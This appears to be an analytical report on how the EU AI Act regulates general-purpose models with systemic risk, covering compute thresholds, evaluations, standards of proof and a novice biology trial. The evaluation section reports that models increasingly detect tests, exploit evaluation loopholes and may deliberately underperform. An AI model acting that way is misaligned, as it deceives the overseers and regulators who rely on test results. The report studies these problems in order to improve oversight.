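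The distillation exemption is large. A company could use 10²⁶ operations to train a parent model that it never releases, then transfer many of its abilities to a small model and sell that. The small model might stay under the threshold, depending on how much artificial data the parent produced for it. The Commission could still designate the small model as posing systemic risk, but somebody would first have to show that it was unusually capable.

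### Why computation is only a proxy

The Commission calls training computation an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. It chose the measure because it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily. The better argument is probably that computation can be estimated before training, when there is no model to test. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so a provider can often tell before training starts that a model will cross the threshold, and it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing.

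However, computation during training explains less of a model's ability than it did when legislators chose the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from refinement after the main training run and from letting models use more computing power while they answer. Refinement counts towards the threshold, but computation at the time of use doesn't. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing computation at the time of use, says the Act's threshold does not cover it. The paper cites research that lists using more computation at this stage among four ways to build a very capable model below a training threshold. The others are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a model. These three are less effective for staying below the EU's threshold, because the guidelines count most of the computation involved.

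The omission mainly affects which models enter the regulated class. Once a model is in that class, signatories of the Code must consider the computing power available at the time of use when they assess its risks.

Some models above the threshold may also have unremarkable abilities. A provider can try to show this with benchmark scores and technical details when it notifies the Commission, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission holds that a model with strong safeguards still poses systemic risks in the AI Act's sense and that the safeguards are part of how the provider manages them. This is sensible, since people can often remove or bypass safeguards, but it means that the label describes a model's abilities and gives little indication of how dangerous the model is in practice.

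### Whether the threshold has changed

Recital 111 calls the figure an "initial threshold" to be adjusted as technology changes. Under Article 51(3), the European Commission can change it through a delegated act, a type of secondary law that the Parliament and Council can block. In July 2025, before the duties applied, the chairs and vice-chairs of the Code's safety chapter warned in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years. They had written the chapter with only a few companies in mind. They called on the Commission to raise the threshold, speed up the procedure for contesting it, add measures of capability, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks at the frontier.

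France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months. The July 2026 amendments to the Act did not change the threshold, and *Beyond Training* still listed it as in force in September.

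There is a strong case for raising the threshold if the aim is to regulate only the most advanced models, as Article 3 implies. At 10²⁶, for example, the 1.8 × 10²⁵ model above would drop out, and the AI Office's small safety team could concentrate on fewer companies. But better algorithms also let developers reach a given level of ability, including dangerous levels, with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. No single threshold can both limit regulation to the most advanced models and cover smaller models with dangerous abilities. Raising the threshold and more quickly designating smaller models that do well on tests of dangerous skills would probably work better than either change alone, but the Commission has postponed the work on designation criteria that this would require.

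### Mass job loss

Suppose AI agents replace a third of Europe's accountants, translators and customer-service staff within a few years. Bengio and colleagues treat such disruption as a systemic risk in the Report's sense, though the early evidence they cite on employment is as mixed as the UN Panel's. Under the Act, job losses on that scale would clearly affect the EU market and society as a whole. But it would be difficult to show that the risk is specific to the most advanced models, because employers tend to replace staff with whatever is cheap and good enough.

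Even a provider that accepted the risk of job losses could do little about it except make its model worse at tasks such as accounting. The Act's high-risk rules cover software that selects job applicants, but not software that replaces workers. The Report and the UN Panel therefore assess a risk that the Act in practice leaves unregulated. This does not seem to be a mistake in the Act, since governments have better ways to address unemployment, such as taxes, benefits and retraining.

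### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Tens of millions of people use AI companion apps, and Bengio and colleagues report that a small share of these users show increased loneliness and less social engagement. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI links several severe mental health incidents, including deaths, to chatbots that reinforce whatever their users believe.

Of the Code's specified risks, harmful manipulation is the closest to emotional attachment to chatbots. EPD (2025), a network of democracy organisations, quotes a definition of harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" in large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A lonely teenager's attachment to a chatbot doesn't fit this well, because it can form without anyone planning it. Public mental health is on the Code's longer list of examples, but companion apps can run on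 less advanced models, so the risk may again fail the requirement that it be specific to the most advanced ones.

Other rules cover parts of the problem. Besides its transparency rule for chatbots, the Act bans systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting the vulnerabilities of children. If a death involves one of the most capable models, a signatory of the Code must report it to the AI Office within ten days of learning of the model's involvement. But no rule clearly requires providers to study dependence before release. The Commission could fill this gap more easily than the one on jobs, because a provider can measure how its chatbot affects users and change the chatbot's behaviour.

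### A small model with dangerous skills

The Commission can designate a small language model with dangerous abilities as posing systemic risk under Annex XIII. A specialised biological model may not be eligible for designation, because it must first count as a GPAI model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a GPAI model typically took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text.

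*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, though they call these judgements subjective. Other researchers doubt that such tools add much to real-world risk. ESM3 generates proteins instead of human language, and the guidelines give models of "physical systems" as an example of what falls outside the rules. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3.

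The paper also gives 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations as the training compute for the smallest version, which anyone can download. This looks like an error, because the rule of thumb gives only about 6.5 × 10²¹ for that version's 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens. It gives about 4.5 × 10²³ for the 98-billion-parameter version, so the paper's figure more plausibly belongs to the largest model. If so, the gap is wider than the paper suggests, because the freely available version would fall below 10²³ operations as well as fail the language criterion.

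The law and the assessments differ on whether models that predict the structures of many kinds of biological molecule are general-purpose AI. The Report counts them as general-purpose because researchers can adapt them to many tasks. EU legislators evidently had similar models in mind, since Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of a relevant input or output. The guidelines allow for exceptions, and the Commission could revise them to include such models without new legislation, though the Court of Justice would ultimately decide whether the Act's definition covers them.

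### Harm outside Europe

Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level" (*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025)). Suppose a campaign in Brazil uses a model to imitate election officials in phone calls and keeps voters at home. The UN Panel could cover this as a threat to democracy, and the Report could cover it as manipulation. It is unclear whether the Act would require the provider to consider it, because it would have little effect on the EU market. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* argues for a broad reading of "Union market" that includes fundamental rights, but this would expand only the kinds of harm that count, not the places where harm counts.

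The gap is narrower for the worst dangers. A pathogen released in São Paulo could reach Lisbon within a day, so a provider can't assess biological risk for Europe alone. Safeguards built into a model, such as refusing to help make poisons, also tend to work wherever people use it.

Protections that depend on language and local knowledge work less well outside the EU. A provider could meet its European duties by testing for election fraud in the EU's 24 official languages without testing in Swahili or Tagalog. People who speak those languages often live in countries that, as the UN Panel notes, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves. The Act's duties for GPAI models don't apply to models that providers keep off the European market.

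## How models are tested, and who relies on the results

The AI Act and the scientific assessments classify risks differently, but both rely on much the same evidence about what models can do, most of it from evaluations. Bengio and colleagues note that companies and governments rely partly on these tests to make highly consequential decisions about releasing models. Good tests require specialists, computing power and access to the models, and few organisations have all three. The same score may therefore appear in both a UN report and an AI Office file.

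### How a test produces a number

CyberGym is an academic benchmark (a standardised test for comparing models) with 1,507 tasks. In each task, an AI agent receives real software with a known security flaw and must reproduce the flaw. The score is the share of tasks it completes. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, new frontier models reached 83.1% in 2026. The previous generation scored 66.6%, and the figure a year earlier was 22.6%.

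How testers run a benchmark also affects the score. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of task in one attempt out of five. Given one attempt per task, it will score about 20%. Given five independent attempts, with a task counted as solved if any of them works, its expected score is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Both figures are accurate, and which one matters depends on the threat. The higher score is more relevant to an attacker working offline, who can try as often as they like, and the lower one to an intruder whose first failure sets off an alarm.

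The Code deals with this through rules on elicitation, or drawing out a model's full ability. Testers can give the model more computing time, extra software tools, further training or better prompts. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods that match the abilities of likely attackers. The Future of Life Institute's review of eight developers found five-attempt results among the published tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

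METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and then estimates how long a task can be before an AI agent fails half the time. This length is the agent's "time horizon". An agent with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, which is far from reliable. In the UN Panel's chart of these results, the horizon doubled every 6.6 months at first and every 4.6 months after October 2024. These rates are equivalent to growing about 3.5-fold and sixfold a year.

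### One score in a report and in a compliance file

The UN Panel cites the CyberGym score in a passage on dangerous cyber capabilities, mainly those of Anthropic's Mythos model. The passage also describes a 27-year-old flaw that a model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a flaw in video software that automated tools had missed 5 million times. The Panel infers that the same skill helps attackers and defenders, and that international governance has gaps. Its account draws on Anthropic's announcement and a post by engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The Panel did not test the model itself.

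Anthropic has signed the Code, so if it put the model on the EU market, it would also use a score like this to help show which of its own capability tiers the model had reached. It would send the score to the AI Office in the Model Report.

An AI Office official would read the score differently from a member of the UN Panel. A high score is new information for the Panel, but it doesn't put the provider in breach, because the Act allows very capable models if their providers manage the risks. A low score should often worry the AI Office more, because it lets the provider use fewer safeguards and may only mean that the testers gave the model too little time or poor tools.

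People outside the Commission and the company can check how the Panel used the figure, but not whether the AI Office has received it or what officials concluded from it, because Model Reports are confidential.

### Weaknesses in the tests

Bengio and colleagues and the UN Panel describe many of the same problems with evaluations. Some of these problems make models look more capable than they are, and others make them look less capable.

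Many benchmarks have become too easy. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95% in 2026. Once several models score near the top, the benchmark can no longer show which is more capable. This is especially serious for providers, because a test that every new model passes can't show that a dangerous ability is absent.

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions and answers get into a model's training data. The model may then answer from memory and score higher than it would on new questions. This could lead the UN Panel to overestimate progress. A regulator can tolerate such errors more easily, since the usual result is a safeguard the model didn't need. Evaluators increasingly keep their test data private to prevent contamination.

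A model can look safer than it is if it recognizes that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds that a model might deliberately underperform on such tests, with or without instructions from a person. These problems particularly weaken the evidence in a Model Report, because much of it comes from tests the provider ran before release.

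Most of the evidence also comes from the companies. The Panel reported in July 2026 that developers largely design the methods for evaluating their own models' safety, and that government experts mainly see the data developers choose to share. The Commission gained the power to demand more the following month, but in October Virkkunen still thought that companies were not spending enough time and resources on testing, according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, 'major' incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*.

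The Code calls for independent testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the access outside evaluators should get, including to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. In practice, outside testers' access before release has ranged from none to more than 20 business days.

In red-teaming, people deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses, but even good outside testers can miss some. Bengio and colleagues warn that the results depend on who is on the team, what instructions and tools they have, and how many attacks they try, and that finding no flaw doesn't show that the risk is low. A provider's statement that its red team found nothing is therefore weak evidence unless the AI Office also knows how thoroughly the team tested the model.

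### The model or the deployed system

The UN Panel finds that "the unit of evaluation must be the deployed system", meaning the model together with its tools, environment and users. The Act's duties for GPAI providers apply to the model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) states that its safety chapter is relevant only to providers of GPAI models with systemic risk, "not AI systems".

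Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The friendlier models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. A company could make the same change to a model it had bought, and the original provider's tests would not detect it.

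The Code narrows the gap by requiring signatories to consider context and match their tests to the model's expected use. The table compares these requirements with the four parts of a deployed system that the UN Panel names.

| Part of the system | What signatories of the Code must examine |
| --- | --- |
| Model | Its abilities and tendencies, for each systemic risk in the AI Act's sense |
| Tools | Tools and supporting software that fit the expected use |
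| Environment | Expected conditions of use, but not each customer's own network |
| Users | Likely attackers before release; ordinary users mostly through monitoring afterwards |

Suppose a water company connects a model to the software that controls its pumps. The model's provider may have tested it with typical software tools, but not with this company's pumps, passwords and staff. The Act treats AI systems in critical infrastructure as high-risk, so somebody will have to manage the risks of the whole system, but those rules don't begin until December 2027. Until then, the Code is the most detailed set of testing requirements under the Act, and it doesn't cover testing with the company's own pumps, passwords and staff.

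The Act's approach still has a good justification, because a provider can't test thousands of products that don't exist yet, and some dangers are much the same in all of them. If a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, so can every product built on it unless someone adds safeguards. Testing the model once is the most efficient way to find this out. Tests of whole systems matter more for agents, whose effects depend on what they can access. The UN Panel also notes that tests of a single agent can't detect dangers that arise when several agents interact. The Code's focus on the model therefore suits testing for weapons knowledge much better than testing for loss of control.

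When one company supplies both the model and the product, as with developers' own chatbots, the AI Office oversees both and could close more of the gap. For other products, model providers and national authorities would have to exchange test results, and many of those authorities are new.

### The Commission's testing capacity

Most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026). The Commission has started to buy and build its own testing capacity, partly to avoid depending on foreign testers.

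The AI Office has put its technical assistance out to tender in six lots, five of which each cover one risk: weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and "sociotechnical" risks. According to the tender, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, contractors will hold workshops with the Office, describe how harm could occur, propose thresholds and build new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission. Keeping the tools private makes contamination less likely and prevents providers from training their models to pass the tests.

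The weapons contract went to a group led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation. FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes three years of work that includes testing frontier models and briefing the Commission on new developments. One partner, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio (2026), already had a contract to build similar tests for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so the EU and the US are paying some of the same specialists even though they disagree about regulating AI.

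Some of these organisations also have links to the Report. The group's partner SaferAI employs Malcolm Murray, one of the three chapter leads for the 2026 edition, and its subcontractor GovAI had a researcher in the writing group. So people from the same organisations design tests for the regulator and help summarise the science for governments. This should make the tests and the Report more consistent, but a mistaken assumption, for example about how novices build weapons, could also enter both.

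The Commission plans to add testing capacity in 2027 by supporting a European centre for evaluating models. The centre will help providers comply with the Code but will not certify anyone. The Joint Research Centre (JRC) and the EU's cybersecurity agency are developing a separate platform, which organisations such as hospitals or power companies could use to try out AI for their own defence. The Commission does not intend the platform for checking compliance with the Act.

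The JRC also works on how much testing the law can demand. Its staff and AI Office staff published a paper on this in the journal *Science* in February 2026, writing in a personal capacity. As the Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026) explains, the paper applies proportionality, a core principle of EU law, to evaluations in three steps:

- **Suitability:** does the test provide enough information about a specific risk?
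- **Necessity:** would a less burdensome test provide comparable information?
- **Balancing:** is the information worth the burden?

Suppose a two-day automated test provides about as much information about a model's hacking skill as a month of work by ten experts. A researcher could run both and cite whichever seemed better, but an official who required the expert work would probably fail the necessity step. The paper therefore asks researchers who design tests to record how burdensome the tests are as well as how informative. Academic papers seldom do this in a way that officials could use.

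The JRC also commissions outside research. It published a collection of studies on GPAI models to inform work under the Act (Joint Research Centre, 2025), including *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) and *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). The studies don't represent the Commission's position. Work on sorting models by capability is particularly useful because the Act still relies mainly on training computation to decide which providers have extra duties.

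The EU Scientific Panel could connect this research with enforcement, but its work on evaluations is still being planned. At the November 2026 meeting, the AI Office also invited members to propose further topics, according to the European Commission.

### The international network and its joint tests

Government testers from different countries cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the name the Code still uses. Members changed the name and mandate at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Britain became the coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

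The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not among them. The Report's advisory panel has a Chinese nominee but no American one.

The network has run three joint testing exercises, the first in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. The institutes tested two openly available models in ten languages and found that safeguards worked better in some languages, and against some types of harm, than others. The UN Panel, citing academic research,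 reports that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little training data. This gives the AI Office a reason to ask providers whether their safeguards work in Maltese as well as in English.

The third exercise, in July 2025, covered agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes tests on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The network aimed to develop common practices for testing agents, not to rank models. UK AISI does not list the United States among the participants, although American companies build many of the leading agents.

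In 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice guidance, mainly for independent evaluators. The guidance covers choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, eliciting a model's abilities, and logging and checking test runs. It builds on a document from NIST, the US standards agency, so evaluators who follow it could bring American technical advice into European compliance files.

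Members also published their own papers on open questions. Singapore's institute discussed how to test whole systems, including how to build realistic environments and how to judge both an agent's results and the steps it takes to reach them. The UN Panel's finding on deployed systems calls for this method. The French institute advised testers with limited resources to first ask which decision their work will inform, then start with light tests and go deeper only if they find something. This advice fits well with the JRC's work on proportionality.

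### Whether common tests link law and science

Shared test methods arguably already connect the law to the science more directly than the international reports do. The Code mentions the network but not the Report. The AI Office helped run the network's tests but only comments on the Report through the EU's nominee. For its July action plan, the Commission cited the British institute's research directly, rather than through the Report or the UN Panel, as evidence that AI's cyber abilities are advancing. That research found that the length of cyber tasks models can complete without help has been doubling in a matter of months.

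Unlike test scores, the reports also compare results from many sources and tell officials which kinds of test to distrust. An official who knew only that a model had scored 10% on a test of weapons knowledge might be reassured, but one who had also read that models can recognize when they are being tested would ask how the testers had ruled this out.

If the AI Office keeps its best tests private, independent scientists can't check them, and neither assessment can cite the results. Canada's institute proposes that evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold dangerous data and details that would help people bypass safeguards. Outsiders could then judge whether a test was sound without seeing its questions. The Commission could adopt this approach for its contractors' work.

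The clearest evidence of a strong link would be the Commission relying on a test that the network had developed or checked when it ruled against a provider. External evaluators' reports under the Code would also be evidence if they followed the network's guidance, and the AI Office could publish how many did without revealing any results. Another sign would be a provider repeating its own evaluation because a joint exercise had exposed a weakness in the method.

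None of this has happened publicly. The enforcement steps the Commission has announced so far are requests for information, which rely on companies' answers rather than officials' own measurements. A fine based on test results would give the provider's lawyers every reason to challenge the test, and the Court of Justice might have to decide whether agreement among ten governments' testers shows that it was state of the art.

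## How much evidence is needed to report a risk and to act on it

A test score can be strong enough evidence to include in a UN report but far too weak to justify a fine. Scientists and officials both have to reach conclusions from incomplete evidence, but their mistakes have different consequences. A scientific panel that exaggerates a risk loses credibility, whereas a regulator may take a useful product off the market if it exaggerates a risk, or leave people unprotected if it underestimates one.

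### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers who act early on AI may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". It arises because AI capabilities change quickly and researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects.

The dilemma is much sharper for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities robust, but for risks from future capabilities, researchers rely on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. The 2026 Report concentrates on frontier AI partly because scientists understand it least, so it gives the most coverage to the risks with the weakest evidence.

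The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adopts the idea, citing the Report, and warns that by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to act on it. UN India's *AI explained*, a summary for the public, says instead that the technology may already have moved on. These problems are separate, because in the first people may already have suffered the harm, while in the second researchers may have finished a careful study of a model that hardly anyone still uses.

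The UN Panel nevertheless calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It suggests testing models on realistic tasks, inspecting their internal workings and continuing to measure their effects after release. These methods would produce better evidence sooner, but governments would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

### From broad agreement to a fine

The standard of proof depends on the decision, and so does what has to be proved.

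| Decision | Standard | What it concerns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN Panel finding | Broad consensus among 40 members | Usually AI in general |
| Qualified alert | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk in the AI Act's sense | One model |
| Urgent interim measure | An apparent breach, and a risk of serious damage | One provider and its model |
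| Request to reduce a risk | "Serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation | One model |
| Fine | A finding that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently | One provider's conduct |

"Broad consensus" has no numerical threshold, and the UN Panel's members can also agree that they don't know something. For example, they list the malicious use of biology among the subjects on which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

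A qualified alert requires much less certainty than a statement of fact. A member of the EU Scientific Panel who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model gives usable instructions for attacking hospitals could reasonably vote for an alert, but could not sign a statement that it does. The alert still needs majority support because it can have serious implications for the provider, according to a recital reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025).

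The Commission can also act quickly on incomplete evidence. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It must first find a *prima facie* breach, meaning one that the evidence points to at first sight, and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. An alarming test result would therefore not be enough if the provider appeared to have followed the rules.

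Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. It must also show the provider the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential passages removed. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the full documents in the file. They have no right to see the EU Scientific Panel's internal documents, but the Commission may disclose information that it needs to prove a breach.

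Neither the Act nor the implementing regulation specifies how certain the Commission must be. The nearest guide is competition law, under which the Commission has fined companies for decades. *E.ON Energie AG v European Commission* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2012) concerned a plastic seal that inspectors had put on an office door in Munich. The next morning, they found that the word "VOID" had appeared across it, and the Commission later fined E.ON Energie €38 million for breaking the seal. The company suggested other explanations, including the seal's age and a cleaning product.

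The General Court accepted that judges cannot treat an infringement as proven if they still have doubts. But it held that, because the Commission had direct evidence of the broken seal, the company had to prove the facts behind its alternative explanations and show that they undermined that evidence. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2012) dismissed the company's appeal and found that the General Court had not unduly reversed the burden of proof.

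An AI provider could face a similar argument. Suppose the Commission has logs showing that a company gave outside testers three days with a model instead of the 20 the Code normally calls for. The company might reply that its testers had found a faster method, but it would probably have to produce evidence. The Commission would have to prove that the company's evaluation fell short of Article 55, not that the model was dangerous, and such a shortfall is much easier to establish than the probability of a biological attack.

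Cases that depend on the quality of a test will be harder. *Unravelling the Presumption of Innocence in EU Competition Enforcement*, an article in the journal *World Competition*, points out that reasonable doubt is difficult to identify in a technical field, because something may be evident to an expert but not to a layman. Judges would have to decide whether a dispute between two groups of evaluators reflected real doubt or existed only because someone had paid for it.

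### What the precautionary principle permits

EU law lets authorities protect people before scientists agree on a risk. The EU treaties make the precautionary principle one of the foundations of environmental policy, and the courts have extended it to public health. In 1996 the Commission banned exports of British beef after scientists linked a fatal human brain disease to BSE, a cattle disease. The Court of Justice upheld the ban in *United Kingdom v Commission* (1998), holding that the EU institutions need not wait until the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent.

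In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. EU governments had imposed the ban because they feared that bacteria resistant to the antibiotic would spread to people, although the EU's own scientific committee had advised that the evidence did not justify it. But the court ruled that authorities cannot act on a purely hypothetical risk, and that if they depart from their scientists' advice, they must give reasons of comparable scientific quality.

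In a 2000 communication, the European Commission added that precautionary measures should be proportionate, consistent with similar measures, and open to revision as the science improves. It also wanted officials to examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting.

These rules developed around food and the environment, but their reasoning applies fairly well to AI. The Commission could act on a risk that the UN Panel considers poorly understood, provided it had some scientific basis for concern. The Code's safety chapter explicitly refers to the precautionary principle for systemic risks, as the AI Act defines them, that can't yet be fully assessed from the available data. The principle probably wouldn't make a fine easier to impose, though, because a fine punishes a past breach and precaution is meant to prevent harm.

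### The argument for waiting

Companies and governments that oppose early regulation often argue that regulators should wait for scientific consensus. This argument has four premises, each open to objection.

1. *Rules based on mistaken facts do harm.* They can burden companies with useless work and give the public false reassurance. However, legislators can write rules that change with the evidence, as the Code does by referring to the state of the art. Companies also build products and business models around the absence of rules, so waiting can entrench mistakes too.
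2. *Consensus is the best sign that the facts are right.* United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) calls expert consensus a critical component of international cooperation on new technologies. But a lack of consensus on a danger is not evidence of safety. The 75 experts behind the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) often withheld confident views because a consensus was "still being forged", not because they had found the risks to be small.
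3. *Waiting will produce the missing evidence.* This is true of much academic research. But AI companies hold many of the most important data, including test results, usage logs and internal incident reports. If nobody can compel them to share these, a regulator could wait for years and learn little.
4. *Little serious or irreversible harm will happen in the meantime.* This is plausible for some risks, such as chatbots that give bad restaurant recommendations. It is much less certain for hacking or weapons, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has published its parameters for anyone to download.

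The premise about waiting is the weakest. A rule that requires companies to test their models and share the results doesn't assume the models are dangerous. It would help scientists find out whether they are, so anyone who wants more evidence before regulators impose restrictions has good reason to support it.

### The argument for acting early

The opposite argument also has four premises.

1. *Some possible harms are too severe to risk.* An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people. But advocates can justify almost any measure by imagining a sufficiently terrible outcome, which is why the *Pfizer* judgment excludes purely hypothetical risks.
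2. *Conclusive evidence will come too late.* This has been a problem for AI, but less so for some risks than others. Researchers can measure hacking skills within days of a model's release, and a regulator could reasonably wait that long.
3. *Regulators can correct early rules later.* They can, but they often take a long time to do it, as the EU's still unchanged computing threshold shows.
4. *Early rules will reduce the risk.* They may not. If models give novices little practical help with biology, filters that block biological questions will prevent few attacks and will annoy many legitimate researchers. Determined attackers may also use a model from a provider that ignores the rules.

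Both arguments go wrong when they treat regulation as a single act. Requesting a document and withdrawing a model are both regulation, but they need very different amounts of evidence. A simple calculation from decision theory shows why. Let *p* be the probability of a harm, *L* its cost, *e* the share of the expected harm that a measure would prevent, and *C* the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking if its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

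p × e × L > C, or p > C ÷ (e × L)

Suppose a model could cause €10 billion in harm. Extra testing that costs €5 million and prevents a tenth of the expected harm is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 0.5%. Withdrawing the model would cost €2 billion and prevent 80% of the expected harm, so it is worthwhile only if the probability is above 25%. An official who thinks the probability is about 5% should therefore require the testing and leave the model on the market.

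Nobody has reliable figures for AI, and people who put extra weight on avoiding catastrophes would act at a lower probability than the formula implies. But officials often don't need a precise probability to judge that a measure is cheap. The case for acting early is therefore strong for testing, reporting and record-keeping, while the case for waiting is stronger for bans and recalls.

### A trial with 153 novices

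Biological misuse is a good test case for these arguments because companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 without conclusive evidence of the risk. Many tests of models' biological skills use written questions, and leading models have outperformed experts on them. But answering questions about an experiment is easier than helping a beginner carry it out.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied that difference in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

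Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a type of virus that researchers use in gene therapy. Participants received goals and safety training but no instructions for the experiments. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each participant belonged to. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome, completion of the three central tasks, before the trial began.

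Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed significance in the full sample but was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group also finished the task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people in the AI group than in the internet group reached the step.

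Because there were so few successes, a statistical model fitted after the trial combined the results of all the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI assistance might therefore have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The trial was too small to settle whether AI helps novices, because the tasks turned out much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. At the success rate they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds. It would therefore be wrong to report either that AI helps novices or that it does not.

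A company and a scientist can agree on a trial's numbers but respond to them differently because they place the burden of proof on opposite sides. A company that adds safeguards unless it can rule out a doubling of success must add them here, because the plausible range goes up to 2.62 times. A scientist who reports an effect only when the data demonstrate one must report that the main result was negative.

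Other features of the trial could have made the danger look smaller or larger than it is:

- Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. A skilled user might have got more help.
- They worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, set up equipment or join the tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to do all of this.
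- The models had no safety filters, so they may have been more helpful than the versions that the public could use.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that reviewed the ethical risks of publication and authorised it. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or implementation. Independent assessment and advance registration also make it hard to see how a funder could have influenced the main result.

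### What the assessments and the Code make of it

Bengio and colleagues considered evidence published before December 2025, so they could not include the trial, which appeared in February 2026. They report that general-purpose AI can provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, but that it is still difficult to tell how much material obstacles hinder attackers. The trial supports this caution, since many participants who could obtain good instructions still failed in the laboratory.

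In July 2026 the UN Panel wrote that, according to studies, AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents. It added that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. The first statement is stronger than the trial alone would justify, and the Panel doesn't explain how it weighed studies of written answers against laboratory work.

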